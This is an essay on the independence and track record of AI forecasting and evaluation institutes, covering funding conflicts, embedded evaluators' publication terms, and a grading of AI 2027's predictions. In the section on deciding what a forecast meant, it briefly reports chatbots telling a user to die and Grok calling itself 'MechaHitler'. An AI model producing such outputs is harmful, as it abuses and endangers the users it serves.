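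Critics took the move as proof that Epoch AI's research had been helping AI companies all along. It isn't proof, because Epoch AI published most of its data for anyone to use. But designing a task that tests whether an AI can do an accountant's job takes the same skills as designing one that trains an AI to do it, and companies pay far more for training tasks than donors pay for tests.

An institute can't forbid its staff to leave, and movement between companies and institutes also brings knowledge into the institutes, as when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and started the AI Futures Project. But an institute can reduce conflicts of interest while staff are preparing to leave. Besiroglu and Erdil stayed at the nonprofit for about a month after announcing their company. During a period like that, an institute could take departing staff off any work that affects their new employer. It could also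 require staff to report job talks or plans to start a company when those begin.

People also move from funders to companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he stays comfortable even if his Anthropic shares lose their value, but he admits that they might still distort his incentives. A reader asked why someone whose job might involve judging a model unsafe should accept shares at all. The question is fair, since someone paid only a salary would have much less to lose.

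### What embedded evaluators may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look better than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

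In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can do as much harm as a redaction, because if a report on a model's dangers comes out three months late, OpenAI may already have replaced the model.

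Even a short redaction can remove the part of a report that readers most need, as happened with METR's November report on Anthropic. The company removed much of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, because an account of how AI made one company's research faster would also show its rivals how to speed up theirs. But the missing material included METR's reasons for thinking that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

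Lifland and colleagues still built on the estimate, and they call the report the biggest single influence on their November forecast. Because of that forecast, they consider it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow down the development of advanced AI. A government that took their advice would be acting partly on evidence that the public can't see.

It is also hard to guess which way a company would want to slant such a report, because rapid progress attracts investors but alarms regulators, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR did use its freedom to criticise, concluding the same month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A second outside group could reduce the remaining doubt by reading the full text and stating publicly whether the hidden parts support METR's conclusions.

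### The MisAnthropic statement and effective altruism

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control yet "races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls the attempt to build such AI "reckless". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also object to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally.

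About 430 people had signed by the next evening, as Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. They included MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and the Future of Life Institute's chair and president. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, has said that some groups backed the statement privately but feared for their funding. This is hard to check, because a group afraid of losing funding would have the same reason not to say so. Of the roughly ninety people named on the statement's website, none gives an affiliation with METR, Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute or the AI Futures Project. Fear for their funding could explain this, but METR could hardly go on examining a company it had publicly condemned, and others may have thought it unfair to single out Anthropic. An anonymous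 survey of nonprofit staff, run by someone outside the field, would be better evidence than the remark or the list.

The day after the statement appeared, the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, where Hendrycks also publishes, ran a broader attack, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams argues that effective altruists are too close to the AI industry and too willing to let machines run the future, and wants humanists to lead instead.

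The effective altruism movement has close ties to Anthropic. In February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined, according to Transformer. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, an essay on the movement's forum, points out that the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that can exercise significant control over Anthropic. Such ties may not silence criticism. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute grew up among many of the same people and donors, yet their leaders signed the statement.

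Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, when a departing researcher, Jacob Coxon, said it was gambling with people's lives. The company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Berger had addressed funding before the November dispute, telling Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He also said he didn't think Coefficient Giving had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. His comments don't establish how the foundation would treat an institute that campaigned against both companies.

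The Trump administration attacks the movement for the opposite reason, accusing it of spreading "doom" about AI, as Forlini (2026) describes in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Being attacked from both sides doesn't prove that anyone is independent, because a person who exaggerates the dangers of AI could still help a company that advertises itself as careful.

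Shared beliefs can limit research even where nobody has money at stake. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the field recruits people and produces knowledge. They argued that online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read a forum, get career advice there, win a prize judged by its regular writers and then join an institute that they advise. Although no step is improper, people who doubt the shared assumptions are likely to drop out along the way. The assumptions may still be right, but agreement among several institutes is weaker evidence than it looks, and readers can't detect this problem from a list of donors.

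### Checks a reader can apply

RAND's rules are a reasonable standard for disclosure. According to the report by Sarma and colleagues, RAND names the source of funding for each published study, screens projects for conflicts of interest and requires staff to disclose their own. RAND's AI centre also publishes a complete list of donors. Epoch AI now lists gifts of $70,000 or more with their dates and amounts, and discloses that it has contracts with large AI companies. A reader should also look for what each funder receives in return. The FrontierMath contributors needed to know both that OpenAI was paying and that it would get the solutions.

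For an institute that works inside a company, the most important document is the agreement on publication. It should state who may remove text, for what reasons, and how long the company can delay a report. Redactions should be visible, with a note on the kind of evidence removed. If the institute can't publish the agreement, it can at least describe these terms in writing, and readers can consider a refusal when judging its independence.

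Outside review is most useful when some reviewers expect to disagree. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who thinks AI will change society much more slowly. They also disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which RAND researchers then checked and revised. Few readers would have thought to ask about this, though the report concerns those companies' future.

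The hardest evidence of an institute's independence to fake is a record of findings that a funder or host didn't want. Examples include METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report and Epoch AI's low score for o3. A new institute has no such record, and a short run of favourable reports may only mean that there was little to criticise. A long run is more suspicious. If an honest evaluator would find a serious fault in one in five assessments, and the assessments were independent, the chance of finding none in fifteen would be about 3.5 percent (0.8¹⁵). A funder who sees such a run should ask whether the institute has any finished but unpublished reports.

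## Checking whether the forecasts were right

An institute can be independent of everyone and still be wrong about AI. Its funders can go back over its old forecasts, but they need to do it systematically, because staff tend to quote the predictions that came true. The check has five steps:

1. Collect every dated claim the institute has made, including those in blog posts and interviews that nobody mentions any more.
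2. Write down what would count as each claim coming true, before looking up what happened.
3. Score the claims. The Brier score works for probabilities. For a quantity such as revenue, compare the forecast with the real figure, or the forecast date with the real date.
4. Score a simple rule on the same questions, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue", along with other people who made forecasts at about the same time.
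5. List the important developments that the institute never mentioned.

Without the simple rule, an institute can get credit for easy predictions. In AI 2027, for example, the leading AI company has a document that sets out how its model should behave. The AI Futures Project admits that real companies already had such documents when the scenario came out.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a good forecast to check because it contains many numbers and dates, and Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was "predictive accuracy". In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025. For each numerical prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

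OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after about six months. Dividing the scenario's time by the real time gives a multiplier between a third and a half.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
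| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in AI 2027. The scenario has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those times by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

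The grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where the scenario had done fairly well. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The AI Futures Project instead averaged by category, so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58 to 66 percent. The team's choice of the lower-scoring method is somewhat reassuring.

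In July the team added a note that newer data suggested about 75 percent, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. They had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one they missed on SWE-bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but an assessment of the team's record should count every prediction.

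A multiplier is also a poor way to record something that may never happen. In AI 2027's account of mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring chips. Lifland and colleagues found no sign of this by August 2026. The scenario also has the leading company secure itself against criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees, but they noted that this standard doesn't clearly cover attacks by AI agents. They wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure against such attacks by then.

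Grades can also change quickly. In August, the team still rated AI's contribution to AI research as far behind the scenario, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how large that contribution was when the scenario began. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues rated the contribution as five months ahead of the scenario.

### Deciding what a forecast meant

The graph of time horizons that the team published with AI 2027 contained an error. METR's time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the team's actual model. Lifland and Kokotajlo rightly report both figures. A grader who can use only one should use the figure based on the published curve, because that is the forecast readers saw.

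Some predictions have exceptions that are hard to apply. AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded anything that users deliberately provoked, but users had provoked only some of Grok's behaviour. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the prediction was right.

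The team's median dates for advanced AI have a similar problem. According to Lifland and colleagues, the supporting documents implied until August 2026 that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but the forecasters had hardly thought about this, and some were assuming no slowdown. The dates now apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer, but nobody will be able to score the dates if governments impose a pause.

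Forecasters may also be tempted to change the measure after a miss. The team's biggest error was about how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. In August the team wondered whether it should have picked a different survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A different question may have been better, but the original forecast still has to count as a miss.

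### Comparisons and outside graders

On SWE-bench, the simple rule of predicting no change was more accurate than AI 2027. The best score was 72 percent when AI 2027 came out, so the rule would have been wrong by 2.5 percentage points in mid-2025, while AI 2027 was wrong by 10.5. The same rule would have done very badly on revenue, because OpenAI was growing so quickly.

The respondents to AI Digest's survey are a useful comparison for AI 2027 because half of them, according to Epoch AI, expected human-level machines by 2030. They too were over-optimistic about SWE-bench, predicting a best score of 88 percent at the end of 2025, when the actual best was 81 percent. But they underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, while AI 2027's revenue forecast was within about 10 percent of OpenAI's figure. AI 2027 therefore seems to reflect some knowledge of the AI business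 that other people with short timelines lacked.

The grades described so far all come from the authors. They publish a spreadsheet of their predictions and results, so anyone can repeat the work, but few people have. One reader did so in autumn 2025 and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. *Checking in on AI-2027* concludes that progress was about a month behind the scenario, and that every prediction for August had "essentially" come true by the end of September. Taking five months to make four months of predicted progress is 80 percent of the forecast pace. This assessment was more generous than the authors' own, and too generous on SWE-bench, where no model had reached the 85 percent predicted for the summer even by the end of the year.

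An outsider may not judge more strictly, especially one who already takes the scenario seriously. A funder could pay two people who disagree about AI to grade the same list separately, then examine the predictions they graded differently.

### Which groups came closest

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over about 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that whatever they say will happen in six months will probably take six to 18 months.

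Some forecasts were off by decades. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted such progress in July 2025, and Gary Marcus had called the idea "pure fantasy".

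Todd also scored his own forecasts. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40 percent a year before then and 94 percent by September 2026. He expected 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025.

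He gives two reasons for underestimating how fast AI would improve. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by adding similar numbers of points each year, but low scores tend to grow by multiplication. If a score rises from 5 to 10 percent in one year, adding another five points gives a forecast of 15 percent for the next year, while another doubling would give 20.

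Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts, though he relies on its authors' own estimate of the pace.

A weakness of Todd's ranking is that the more optimistic groups were also the more accurate, except that company leaders slightly overshot. When AI advances faster than expected, the most optimistic forecasters will look wisest, whether they understood the technology or were just enthusiastic. The questions also depend heavily on one another, since a better model raises scores on most benchmarks at once. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated AI progress, but the tournament covered some of the same years, so it isn't fully independent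 evidence. Only forecasts from a period when AI advanced more slowly than people expected could show which forecasters were knowledgeable and which were just enthusiastic.

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd may prove too optimistic about revenue, since he expected the leading companies to be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026. An institute that advises a labour ministry should therefore be careful about applying the lesson that everyone underestimated AI.

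### The longer record

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had left RAND to found the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. It included pocket telephones, but also human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright had judges review the list after the deadline, and they considered about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, compared with less than half in every other field. If "very likely" means a probability of at least 80 percent, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated about computers and communications but badly overconfident about nearly everything else.

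They probably did well on computers because the machines kept getting cheaper and faster at the same steady rate as in previous years. Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model had similarly mixed results, according to a review by Scott Alexander quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, both of which had long records. Cotra's assumption about how fast algorithms would improve was far too low, and it came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition task. Checking each input is more useful here than grading the final date, because the next forecaster can then see which number to research.

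Most predictions about AI itself came without any such inputs. Sarma and colleagues note that people usually made them informally, with vague targets, and that nobody tracked them. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that those of experts looked just like past failures. The comparison is a little unfair, because a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date before then, so the failures were bound to include the forecasters who expected AI soonest. The usual answer of 15 to 25 years may also turn out right this time. In 2012 it meant a date between 2027 and 2037, which is where many forecasts now fall. If it does turn out right, forecasters will deserve little credit, because they had been giving the same answer for decades.

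The Foresight Institute's record on nanotechnology is difficult to score. In its own history, the institute says it is confident that important technologies will eventually reach the limits set by physical law, but that nobody can predict "how, when, and at what cost". This is consistent with exploratory engineering, which can't determine when a technology will arrive. Forty years have passed without an assembler, but the institute's central claim has no deadline, so even another forty years without one would not count against it.

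A funder can still learn from what the institute did. It presumably offered its Grand Prize because it thought somebody might win it fairly soon, but the prize is still unclaimed after thirty years. The institute also put most of its early effort into nanotechnology, which has advanced more slowly than AI, and this was arguably a more serious mistake than a wrong date would have been. An institute that can't give a date for its goal could at least name intermediate steps and say when it expects each one, as the chip industry did.

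### Forecasts that change what happens

The chip industry's best-known forecast is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later revised the rate to every two years. Companies then began to plan around it. A chip maker that expected its rivals to double the number again had to keep up or lose customers, and the industry's trade association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's view that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

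Forecasts can affect the events they predict, which is called reflexivity and makes forecasting records harder to judge. Suppose investors will fund a project only if forecasters give it at least a 50 percent chance of success, and projects succeed 80 percent of the time with funding and 10 percent without it. Over many such projects, a forecaster who always announced 80 percent would be perfectly calibrated, and so would one who always announced 10 percent, even though the first helped the projects succeed and the second caused most of them to fail.

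Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, and also make regulation seem more urgent. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make governments complacent. They add that forecasters and AI companies belong to the same social networks, so both groups may make the same mistakes. For these reasons, a grader should ask who acted on a forecast as well as whether it came true.

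### Did the institutes speed AI up?

Some people think that foresight institutes brought advanced AI closer by introducing founders of AI companies to investors and by making the goal sound exciting. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were setting up the AI company DeepMind in London, spoke at the Singularity Institute's yearly Singularity Summit. There they got to know Peter Thiel, one of the institute's donors, whose venture fund became an early investor in DeepMind. Google bought the company in 2014. In January 2015 Elon Musk attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, and that December he, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI. Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky by then wanted to shut down companies like OpenAI, but Altman specifically mentioned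 the funding of DeepMind and the decision to start OpenAI.

The case that the summit helped DeepMind is fairly good. In 2010 most investors wouldn't consider a company that wanted to build general intelligence, and the summit was one of the few places to meet someone who would. But Hassabis and Legg had already decided to start DeepMind. If they had failed to raise money, they could have tried again after the success of deep learning in 2012, when Google and others began hiring as many neural network researchers as they could. The introduction probably saved them two or three years at most.

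The Puerto Rico conference probably mattered less to OpenAI. Musk had already invested in DeepMind and praised *Superintelligence* before he attended. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity would almost certainly not stop developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The institutes' ideas seem to have influenced OpenAI more than the meetings they hosted. People who had learned from Bostrom and Yudkowsky that the first superintelligence might determine humanity's future had reason both to prevent it and to build it themselves.

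Defenders of the institutes reply that AI would have come anyway, and much of the evidence supports them. The neural network that won the 2012 contest came from the University of Toronto and ran on chips designed for video games, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. OpenAI's main contribution was to train such models on a much larger scale. If it used ten times as much computing power as anyone else would have paid for at the time, and the computing power used for leading models doubles every five months, then OpenAI was 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months, early. This is only a rough illustration, but it seems more plausible that OpenAI sped up AI by a year or two than by a decade.

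The defenders also say that the institutes created the field of AI safety. This is in some tension with their first reply, because if so many people were working towards advanced AI that it would have arrived without the institutes, some of those people would presumably have begun to worry about its safety on their own. Both claims can still be true, because companies can make money from more capable AI and have less reason to pay for research on distant dangers. Yudkowsky was working on alignment more than ten years before any large company employed a team for it.

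The two effects are hard to separate because the same people often caused both. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety concerns, and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute led Anthropic's first large funding round. Anthropic now employs many safety researchers, and METR estimates that the company is improving its models at twice the historical rate. An institute that brings researchers and investors together today could record the companies and projects that follow, then review that record five years later as carefully as it would review a forecast.
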